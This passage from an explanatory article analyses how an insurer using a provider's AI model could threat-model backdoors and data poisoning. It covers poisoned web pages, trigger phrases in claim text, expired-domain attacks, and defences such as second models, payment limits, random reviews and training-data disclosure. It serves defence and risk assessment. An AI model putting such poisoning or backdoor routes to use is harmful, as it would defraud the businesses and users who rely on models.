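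| The model | Influence | Training turns the data into weights |

These labels describe how directly the blogger controls each asset, so a weak label doesn't mean the possible harm is small. The researchers classify a successful backdoor's effect on the model's output as mere "influence", because the backdoor works only when the trigger is present.

Models memorise some of their training data, so an attacker can sometimes inspect that data indirectly by studying a model's answers.

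Limiting a process's access can also stop an attack from spreading. Training only needs to read the dataset. If the insurer gives its fine-tuning program read-only access to the archive, an intruder who takes over that program can spoil one training run but can't permanently alter the archive.

### Matching attacks to capabilities

The analyst lists the assets at each stage of the model's life. For assets the customer controls, the existing security review shows which weaknesses an attacker could use and what capability each would provide. For consumed assets, the analyst records the capabilities they assume an attacker has and the reasons for trusting or distrusting the supplier. Together, these entries form the adversary footprint, F, a set of (asset, capability) pairs.

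The other half of the work is a collection of known attacks, each described by what it requires. Attack t is in scope if

for every (a, c) in Req(t), F contains some (a, c′) with c′ ≥ c

Here a is an asset, c is the weakest capability over a that the attack needs, and c′ ≥ c means c′ equals or includes c.

The researchers demonstrate this with a backdoor in an image model that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker could put the trigger into a public dataset, alter the victim's data during collection or storage, or tamper with the software that modifies images just before training. These methods all require the power to change existing data. But the attacker could also submit new, harmless-looking examples to a data collection pipeline, which requires only "contribute", so the researchers record that capability for training data. To use the backdoor, the attacker must also put the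 trigger on an offensive advertisement and pay for advertising space to get it in front of the model, which requires "make limited changes" over inputs.

Both halves are reusable. When somebody publishes a new attack, the insurer can compare its requirements with the existing footprint without analysing the whole system again.

### The insurer's backdoor calculation

Suppose for now that the insurer uses the provider's model without fine-tuning it. The table compares the results for the full drawing and for a drawing that omits the provider's data collection.

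| Requirement | Data collection on the diagram | Data collection left out |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute to training data | Met, because anyone can publish a page that the provider might collect | Not met, because the diagram shows no training data |
| Make limited changes to inputs | Met, because claimants write the accident description | Met |
| Result | In scope | Out of scope |

The system is the same in both columns. The method also calls for a written justification whenever an attack is out of scope. In the right-hand column, the analyst would write that no outsider can add to the training data. A later reader will probably assume the analyst checked this.

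If the insurer does fine-tune the model, both drawings put data poisoning in scope because the insurer's own archive could be poisoned, but the smaller drawing leaves out the route through the provider's data. The insurer could spend months checking old claims by hand, cross poisoning off the list, and still have a model that learned from poisoned web pages.

The insurer may not need to draw the training data, because it can assume that somebody may have influenced the model. The researchers' own illustration also attaches its assumptions to the pre-trained model. The backdoor entry wouldn't match this assumption, because it names training data, and influence on the model doesn't pass back to the data. The insurer could fix that by adding a second entry for models that arrive already backdoored.

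This shortcut is reasonable and produces the right verdict. However, it doesn't record who could have tampered with the model or how, so the insurer can't tell which evidence would justify changing the assumption. With a single entry for "the model", the insurer could easily count a valid signature as evidence against poisoned web pages as well as against a swapped file.

The matching step also has two weaknesses. The published algorithm checks each requirement separately, and it accepts any capability in the footprint, whoever holds it. A blogger who can contribute text and a policyholder who can file claims would together satisfy the backdoor's requirements, even if they had never met and only one of them knew the trigger. The researchers advise analysts to distinguish between attackers, but this part of the algorithm doesn't. This makes little difference to the insurer, since one fraudster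 can easily publish a page and file a claim, but it would matter more for a model that only ten employees can use. Analysts can avoid the problem by adding the attacker to each entry in the footprint.

The researchers also classify partial control inconsistently. They count arbitrary changes to some of the raw data as "limited changes" to the dataset. But they classify an attacker's control over the whole prompt as "contribute" when the attacker can rewrite the description of a tool that the model uses. A claimant who writes the accident description could fall under either rule, and only "limited changes" meets the backdoor's second requirement. The insurer should count the requirement as met, because a trigger phrase can activate the backdoor from one part of a longer prompt.

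### What would rule the attack out?

The backdoor needs both capabilities, so good evidence that an attacker lacks either one would be enough. The insurer could replace the free-text description with menus and numbers. A claimant could then no longer type an unusual phrase, though the trigger might be a combination of permitted answers, such as a particular date and amount. This change also would not prevent poisoning that needs no trigger, such as a general bias, because that attack requires only influence over the training data.

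For the training data, the insurer would need a reliable record that every source was closed to outsiders. That would exclude the blogger, but data sellers, labellers and the provider's staff could still tamper with the data. A provider that trains on the open web can't supply such a record.

Weaker assurances are easier to get. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with the FBI and other agencies from four countries, advises caution about any model whose developer can't give assurances about its data. The agencies want developers to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromises, an honest provider could sign the certificate even if the data contained poisoned pages it hadn't found.

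NSA would also like providers to describe their filters and supply test results, though it accepts that filtering at this scale is a "best-effort endeavor". Suppose a test shows that a filter removes 99% of planted documents. An attacker then has to plant 100 times as many to get the same number through. This makes the attack harder, but strangers can still add documents to the training data. The insurer should therefore keep the attack in scope and use the test result to judge how likely it is. Since nobody has documented a real case like this, a low priority would be reasonable.

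### Reputation and popularity

The Intel researchers accept two other grounds for trust. They find it easier to trust a large AI company's infrastructure than an anonymous account on a model hub, and easier to trust the validation of a model that many people use and researchers have studied.

A provider's reputation is good evidence about some of the insurer's risks. A large company probably has better protection against intruders than an unknown uploader, and more to lose if it is caught distributing malware. But reputation is weaker evidence about poisoned training data, because outsiders can write poisoned web pages or buy expired domains that images are later downloaded from, whoever the provider is. A well-known provider may even be a more attractive target, since one successful attack would reach more customers.

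Reputation could still matter indirectly if well-known providers filter their data better. The NSA advises choosing reliable providers for this reason, and describes the most reliable as those that give an assurance that they do everything possible to keep poisoned data out. A customer who follows this advice still needs some way to tell a careful provider from one that only gives the assurance.

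A popular model has more users to find ordinary faults, but an attacker can choose a trigger that those users will never enter. There are about 95 quadrillion possible strings of 12 lowercase letters. If users typed a billion random ones every day, they would need about 260,000 years on average to hit a particular string. Wide use offers more protection against a trigger that appears in normal text, such as a company's name. Popular models also attract research, which offers some protection, especially if it includes scans for backdoors. Download counts alone are poor evidence of safety, as the fake Privacy Filter showed.

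### How well has anyone tested the method?

*Threat Modeling for AI* contains no measured evaluation of its method, such as how many threats analysts found or missed, how long the work took, or whether two analysts would reach the same result. The researchers had built software for the matching step but were still assembling the collection of attacks when they wrote the paper. ThreatFinderAI's trial had only seven beginners, but it did compare their results with an expert list.

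The paper does include two worked examples. One is a system that searches a company's documents and gives the results to a language model, which then answers employees' questions. The researchers list seven assets:

- the company's documents
- the model that converts text into numbers for searching
- the database that stores those numbers
- the language model
- the fine-tuning data
- users' questions
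- the generated answers

The list omits the data used to pre-train either model. For the language model, the analysis covers leaked prompts and users who get the model to break its rules. It mentions poisoning only for the company's own documents and the search database. It also uses broad terms such as "read", "write" and "execute" instead of most of the nine capabilities, and records no assumptions about how the language model was made.

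The other example is an agent that writes and tests programs in the language Rust. The researchers mention that its model learned from existing Rust code and documentation, but the only attack they list against the model uses specially written prompts. Much of the training material presumably came from public code projects, where strangers can contribute.

One of the method's own examples leaves out the provider's data and the other includes it without following it up, perhaps partly because both examples are short. The algorithm can't correct such an omission, because it considers only the stages and assets that the analyst has listed. Von der Assen and colleagues' advice to go through every stage of the model's life addresses this problem, and the Intel method provides a way to reason about what the analyst then draws.

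### Acting without access to the cause

For a backdoor that stays in scope, the Intel researchers suggest comparing the model's output with a second model's output or with data from a source that doesn't use AI, such as a self-driving car's laser sensor.

The value of a second model depends on whether the two fail on the same claims. If each model wrongly approves a fraudulent claim with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, both approve it with probability

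P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

Suppose each model approves 5% of fraudulent claims. If their mistakes are independent, both models approve one fraud in 400. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both approve about one in 38. Requiring both models to approve a claim before the insurer pays can also send more honest claims to a handler, up to 8% if each model wrongly holds back 4%.

There is some evidence that models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Possible explanations given in the paper include overlapping web data and similar post-training and designs.

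Those numbers probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models may agree often because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so any claim that they agree too much depends on the baseline. The insurer has less reason to care why the models agree, because it pays out either way when a hard claim fools both.

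A better measure for the insurer would be how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training often fails to produce diverse models unless someone deliberately aims for diversity, so the insurer can't expect it to arise by itself.

Backdoors make the choice of second model more important. The NSA recommends combining several distinct models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. If both of the insurer's models were trained on the same poisoned pages, both could approve every claim that contains the trigger, even if they rarely share other mistakes. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model would be an especially poor choice. The insurer should look for a second model with a different base and, if it can find out, different data sources.

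A check that uses no AI avoids this problem, because web pages in the provider's training data cannot change its result. For example, the insurer could phone the garage to confirm a repair, or compare the price of a stolen bicycle with a shop's catalogue.

Narrower permissions limit the damage instead. In the Rust example, the researchers confine the agent to its project folders and a short list of commands, and require a person to approve changes to the outside packages a program uses. The insurer's model has no such powers to remove, but the insurer can limit the payments that a "pay at once" decision authorizes. If the model can approve payments only up to €500, twice a year for each policyholder, an attacker could use a backdoor to take at most €1,000 per policyholder per year.

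Claims handlers can also review a random sample of the claims that the model approves. If they check a share s of them and recognise fraud with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of k fraudulent claims is

1 − (1 − s·d)ᵏ

If the insurer checks a random 5% of approvals and recognises 80% of the frauds it checks, it has a 4% chance of catching a single fraudulent claim and a 56% chance of catching at least one of 20. Random checks therefore protect poorly against one small fraud but much better against someone who uses a backdoor repeatedly. A caught claim may also contain the trigger, which would help the insurer find the others.

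### Writing an assumption that somebody can check

All of this depends on assumptions that may stop being true. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same document-delivery service, 91 written by master's students and five by experts. About 59% of the assumptions served to exclude threats, but only 30% had a stated purpose in the analysis. One participant assumed that outside companies would behave properly because they had signed service agreements.

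An assumption that rules out a threat needs the most care, because nobody will look at that threat again unless prompted. If the insurer wrongly assumes that an attack is impossible, it takes no precautions, whereas the opposite mistake wastes some money on unneeded ones. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording each assumption with the threats it excludes, so that analysts can reconsider those threats if the assumption turns out to be false. They also describe a template by Adam Shostack that includes the impact if the assumption is wrong and the person who will follow it up.

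The entry "We trust the provider" would meet none of these criteria. The insurer could replace it with separate entries for the training data and the downloaded file.

| Field | Training data | Downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Strangers can contribute through public web pages | Nobody has changed the file since the provider signed it |
| Evidence | The provider says it trains on web text and has published no filter tests | The signature is valid, and the public key comes from the provider's own website |
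| Effect on the threat list | Keeps backdoors and general bias in scope | Removes tampering on the hub |
| Impact if wrong | Unnecessary checks on claims | An attacker's model sorts the claims |
| Response | €500 limit, random reviews, calls to garages | Check the signature at every download |
| Owner | Head of claims | Head of IT security |
| Reopen when | The model or claim form changes, or the provider publishes new evidence | The provider changes its key or reports a break-in |

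The reopening event should be something the owner will notice. A new model version works well because somebody has to install it. "When the training data becomes unsafe" would be useless because nobody at the insurer would see it happen. A fixed review date catches whatever the listed events miss. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* lists assumptions that people can check or challenge later as a normal part of a threat model. The documentation for Amazon's Threat Composer tool, indexed by Ecosyste.ms, treats an assumption that no longer holds as a reason to review the whole threat model.

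The insurer may also accept a threat, and should record that decision too. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the organisation that develops web standards, has a category for "dependency threats", which come from technology that a design relies on but doesn't control. The editors admit that they can't fix such threats but still want designers to list them. If designers accept a threat, the record shows readers that they knew about it and had no reasonable solution at their level.

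Other teams can reuse the entry on training data. As the Intel researchers point out, assumptions about a pre-trained model concern how the provider made it, so they are the same for every product that uses it. The consequences differ between products. If the insurer used the same model for a chatbot on its website, strangers could still have contributed to the training data, but a €500 limit on payments would not stop the chatbot from giving customers false information about their cover.

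## What can a customer find out about a provider's training data?

The insurer planned to review its assumption about the training data whenever the provider published new evidence. That evidence could come from a system card, a summary that EU or Californian law requires, or a bill of materials (a machine-readable list of a model's components).

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between describing a dataset and giving access to it. A description might list the main sources and the dates of collection. Access can mean asking whether a particular page is in the dataset, looking at a sample, or searching all of it.

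A description of the training data may be enough to show the insurer that strangers can contribute to it. But if researchers report a poisoned web page, the insurer can find out whether the provider trained on it only by asking the provider about that page or searching the dataset. A random sample wouldn't help much. If an attacker had planted 250 documents, a sample of 0.1% of the dataset would include at least one only about 22% of the time, and the insurer would still have to recognise it.

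None of the four documents has to provide access.

| Document | What it covers | Since when | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card or model card | Whatever the provider chooses to describe | No fixed date | Usually nobody |
| EU public summary | Sources of data, users' data, artificial data and some processing | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | The European Commission's AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |
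| California's AB 2013 disclosure | A "high-level" summary of the datasets | 1 January 2026 | No named agency, but the state's attorney general can sue |
| Bill of materials | Datasets, software and settings | Voluntary | The customer, if its contract requires one |

System cards and model cards describe a model, its intended use and the tests it went through. Providers write these cards themselves, and outsiders usually can't check their claims about training data. Providers may also publish them late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Google was slow to release the model card for Gemini 2.5, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

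### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. For scraped websites, large providers list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Providers can give less detail about licensed data, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out.

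The list of domains could show the insurer that its model learned from forums or other sites that anyone can edit. But an attacker's small blog or cheap expired domain would probably be in the other 90%. A domain name also doesn't show which pages the provider kept, or whether it removed the comments.

The form has these gaps partly because it is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright. The Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Providers must describe how they respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content, but not how they look for poisoned data.

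The insurer may be entitled to more information than the public because it builds on the model. The same article of the Act requires providers to give such companies documentation on the type and origin of the training data and how it was selected. Most free, open-source models are exempt, so the insurer would have a stronger claim against the provider of a hosted model than against the maker of the model it downloaded.

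California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems for public use in the state. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) says the law's stated aim is to let consumers compare systems. Developers must post "high-level" information on their websites about the sources and size of their datasets, and about licences, personal data, data cleaning and the use of artificial data. But Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level", so developers have a lot of freedom in how much detail they give.

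The California disclosure requires developers to report when they collected the data, which is directly useful for security. For example, Poison Fountain, the project that serves faulty text to crawlers, started around the beginning of 2026. If a provider stopped collecting in mid-2025, the insurer can rule out that project's text without seeing the dataset.

EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. In California, Shen and colleagues expect enforcement through the state's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private company can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost it money. Shen and colleagues suggest that some developers may rationally accept that risk, because an honest disclosure could expose them to much more expensive copyright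 or privacy claims.

Neither regulator can reliably check a description by questioning the finished model, because a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to food labels. US regulators tested random products in 1994 and found that 48% had wrong figures for vitamins A and C. They later gave up random testing. Food inspectors can at least buy a product and send it to a laboratory, but an inspector checking a training summary needs access to the provider's data.

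### What providers publish in practice

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for EU summaries and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models since the duty began. The search took place seven months before the AI Office could impose fines, so the large providers may have published summaries since.

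The researchers also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, though Microsoft had not labelled it as an EU summary. They scored all five on 242 points. The Swiss summary did best, with 92.9% for transparency, and Microsoft's document got 33.3%. Its answer to a question about public data included the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

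A provider can get a high score by filling in the form well without giving a customer much information. Bria AI, for example, got full marks in every section on data sources, but it trained only on licensed data, and the form requires little information about that kind of data.

SpeakLeash published a summary, but its model is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and Mistral had published no summary. A customer could read everything SpeakLeash disclosed and still know very little about the data behind most of the model's training. The insurer should therefore look for a summary of the base model as well.

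Broader measurements also show that companies disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, which had new questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But training data was among the lowest-scoring areas in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies also scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024.

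Of the six companies in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second place to sixth and Anthropic rose to second. The insurer shouldn't use the ranking to choose between them, because it also covers subjects such as computing power and how people use the models.

### A signed record of the training run

A bill of materials could give the insurer more precise information than a summary. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standards for listing software components, now have fields for AI models and datasets. Few organisations use them for AI, partly because the tools are immature and somebody has to keep each list up to date. Most of these lists also depend on the developer's honesty. One tool builds its lists from what developers upload to Hugging Face, so it can't detect a dataset that a developer left out.

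*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by having a neutral platform run the training. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings, but can't run its own code on the platform. The platform trains the model, calculates a digital fingerprint of each input and output, and records the settings, software environment and test results. It signs the record with its own key, so anyone can later check that a given dataset and model belong to that training run.

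The record is quick to produce. In the researchers' tests, it took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Those were small jobs on one computer, and the platform can't yet train language models, but fingerprinting would still be practical on a much larger scale. At four bytes per token, the 5.9 trillion tokens behind Ai2's Olmo 3 would take up about 24 terabytes. A machine that processed one gigabyte a second would finish in under seven hours, compared with weeks for training.

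It is harder to persuade a leading provider to train on someone else's locked-down platform. Other projects instead use special chips to protect the record. This approach could give developers more freedom, but it ties them to particular hardware.

Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format would pass unnoticed, because the platform doesn't check the data's quality or the intent behind it. The record also starts with the finished dataset, so it covers only two elements of the insurer's full drawing: the finished training data and the training program. It doesn't show who wrote the web pages or what the filters removed.

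But a signed record would make later discoveries more useful. If researchers found a poisoned dataset that several providers had downloaded, the insurer could use the dataset's fingerprint to check within minutes whether its model's record contained that exact file. To check for a single page, the insurer would need a fingerprint of every document, and an attacker could still avoid a match by changing one character in each copy.

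The Coalition for Secure AI's 2025 supply-chain guide recommends that providers keep a fuller record, listing each source's exact version, origin, fingerprints and token counts, and every change made during cleaning. A provider that followed this advice could fill in most of the insurer's diagram.

### The diagram for two real models

The table applies the insurer's diagram to Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT models. "Known" means a customer can inspect the element. "Partly known" means the public has only general or indirect evidence about it. "Blank" means the evidence doesn't help a customer judge the risk.

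| Element | Olmo 3 | OpenAI's GPT models | Why a blank matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Known. Most come from Common Crawl | Partly known. Odd tokens suggest that polluted Chinese pages got in | Strangers can write to them |
| Books and licensed text | Known. Anything used is in the published data | Partly known. A court let authors who sued OpenAI inspect training data | Sellers and their suppliers can tamper with it |
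| Filters | Known. Anyone can run them | Blank | They determine how much planted text gets through |
| Labels and example answers | Known. Ai2 publishes this data too | Partly known. OpenAI has used the contractor Mercor | Contractors, or intruders in their systems, can change them |
| Users' chats | Known. Any that Ai2 used are in the published data | Partly known. The terms show whose chats OpenAI may use | Users can submit false ratings and text |
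| Text from other models | Partly known. The text is public, but not all the data behind those models | Blank | Hidden traits can pass from teacher to student |
| Access to stored data | Partly known. Outsiders can inspect the result, but not who had access | Blank | Staff or intruders can change it |
| Proof that this data produced this model | Partly known. Ai2 published both | Blank | The provider could have trained on something else |

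For a GPT model released since August 2025, the insurer should also look for the EU summary, which could fill in some of the second column. It should check OpenAI's disclosure under the California law too. Neither document is likely to give details about the filters or access to stored data, because the laws require only a general description of how providers process data.

The missing information about filters matters most, because a credible test of how much planted text they stop could change the insurer's precautions. A longer list of websites might not change them, since the insurer already assumes that strangers can contribute to the web pages. Graf and colleagues ran such a test for Olmo 3, but the insurer has no comparable figure for a GPT model.

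Some of the information that the laws require providers to disclose does little to help a customer judge whether someone could have tampered with the training data. A web page's copyright status doesn't affect how easily it could be altered, and the exact size of the dataset matters little if 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor.

Olmo 3's column is mostly complete, so the insurer can investigate a specific warning itself instead of waiting for the provider to reply. For example, it could search the data for its own name next to suspicious instructions, though it couldn't read all 5.9 trillion tokens. This access doesn't make Olmo 3 the safer model, because attackers can study the same data to plan an attack, and somebody still has to search it for problems.

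### Who is responsible for the data?

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and aims to make exactly one party accountable for each component. The model provider is accountable for training data and should check its sources and track the data from its raw form to the final model. The customer's responsibilities depend on how it gets the model.

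| How the customer gets the model | Customer's duties for the model | Provider's duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
| A finished application, such as ChatGPT | None | The model, its safety and its training data |
| A cloud platform that offers several models | Evaluate models and choose a supplier | The model |
| Its own copy on rented machines | Obtain, license and deploy the model, and make sure it is safe | Depends on where the model came from |

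The last row is a problem for the insurer. The coalition lists downloaded models such as Llama under this arrangement and gives the customer "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior". But a company that downloads Llama can't see the training data, let alone govern it. In another table, the coalition marks the same layer as both customer-owned and provider-managed, which doesn't fit its rule of one accountable party.

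A more workable division of responsibility would make the provider answerable for what it put into the model and the customer for deciding whether to use it.

To make that decision, a customer needs evidence. CoSAI recommends asking a model provider for at least these documents:

- a model card
- documentation of the training data
- bias evaluations
- results from people who tried to make the model misbehave
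- a bill of materials for its software

The coalition's 2025 guide goes further and recommends policies against deploying any model without proper provenance records. If the insurer applied this recommendation strictly, it would have to rule out many leading models. It could instead respond to missing records by tightening payment limits and adding manual checks. The framework has no penalties, so the insurer needs a contract that specifies what happens if a provider refuses to hand over evidence or supplies a false record.

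### Should providers disclose more?

Providers object that the make-up of their training data is a trade secret. A competitor that knew which sources made a model good at mathematics could use the same ones. In 2025, xAI sued to block the California law, arguing in part that it put trade secrets at risk. Goodwin (2025) warns that disclosure also invites scrutiny over security, bias, copyright and privacy. That concern has grown since a Munich court held in November 2025 that song lyrics memorised by an OpenAI model were infringing copies, a case that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

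Some evidence supports the security argument for secrecy. The expired-domain attack relied on public lists of links, and attackers can practise on published filters. Even a service that only confirmed whether a page was in the dataset would help attackers, because they could check whether their planted page had got in without waiting for the model.

Keeping training data secret offers weak protection when so much of it comes from the open web. Graf and colleagues' simulated attacker succeeded without inside knowledge. Publishing the data also helps defenders, as it did when Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb.

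Customers and regulators also have a strong argument that the customer bears the risk. If a poisoned model leads the insurer to pay a fraudulent claim, the insurer loses the money while the provider's trade secret stays safe. The insurer also can't reward careful filtering without evidence of it, so providers have less reason to spend money on it.

Publishing collection dates, the broad types of source and the results of filter tests would help customers and give attackers little. Publishing exact filter settings and a searchable copy of the data would help attackers more. Providers could instead show those to an independent auditor, who would publish the findings without the details. The auditor could also plant harmless test documents among the incoming pages and count how many reached the finished dataset.

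An insurer that buys a hosted model could ask for some of this in its contract. The most valuable clause might require the provider to warn customers if it discovers poisoned data in a model they already use. The insurer could then stop automatic payments the same day, even if the provider never revealed which web page the data came from.
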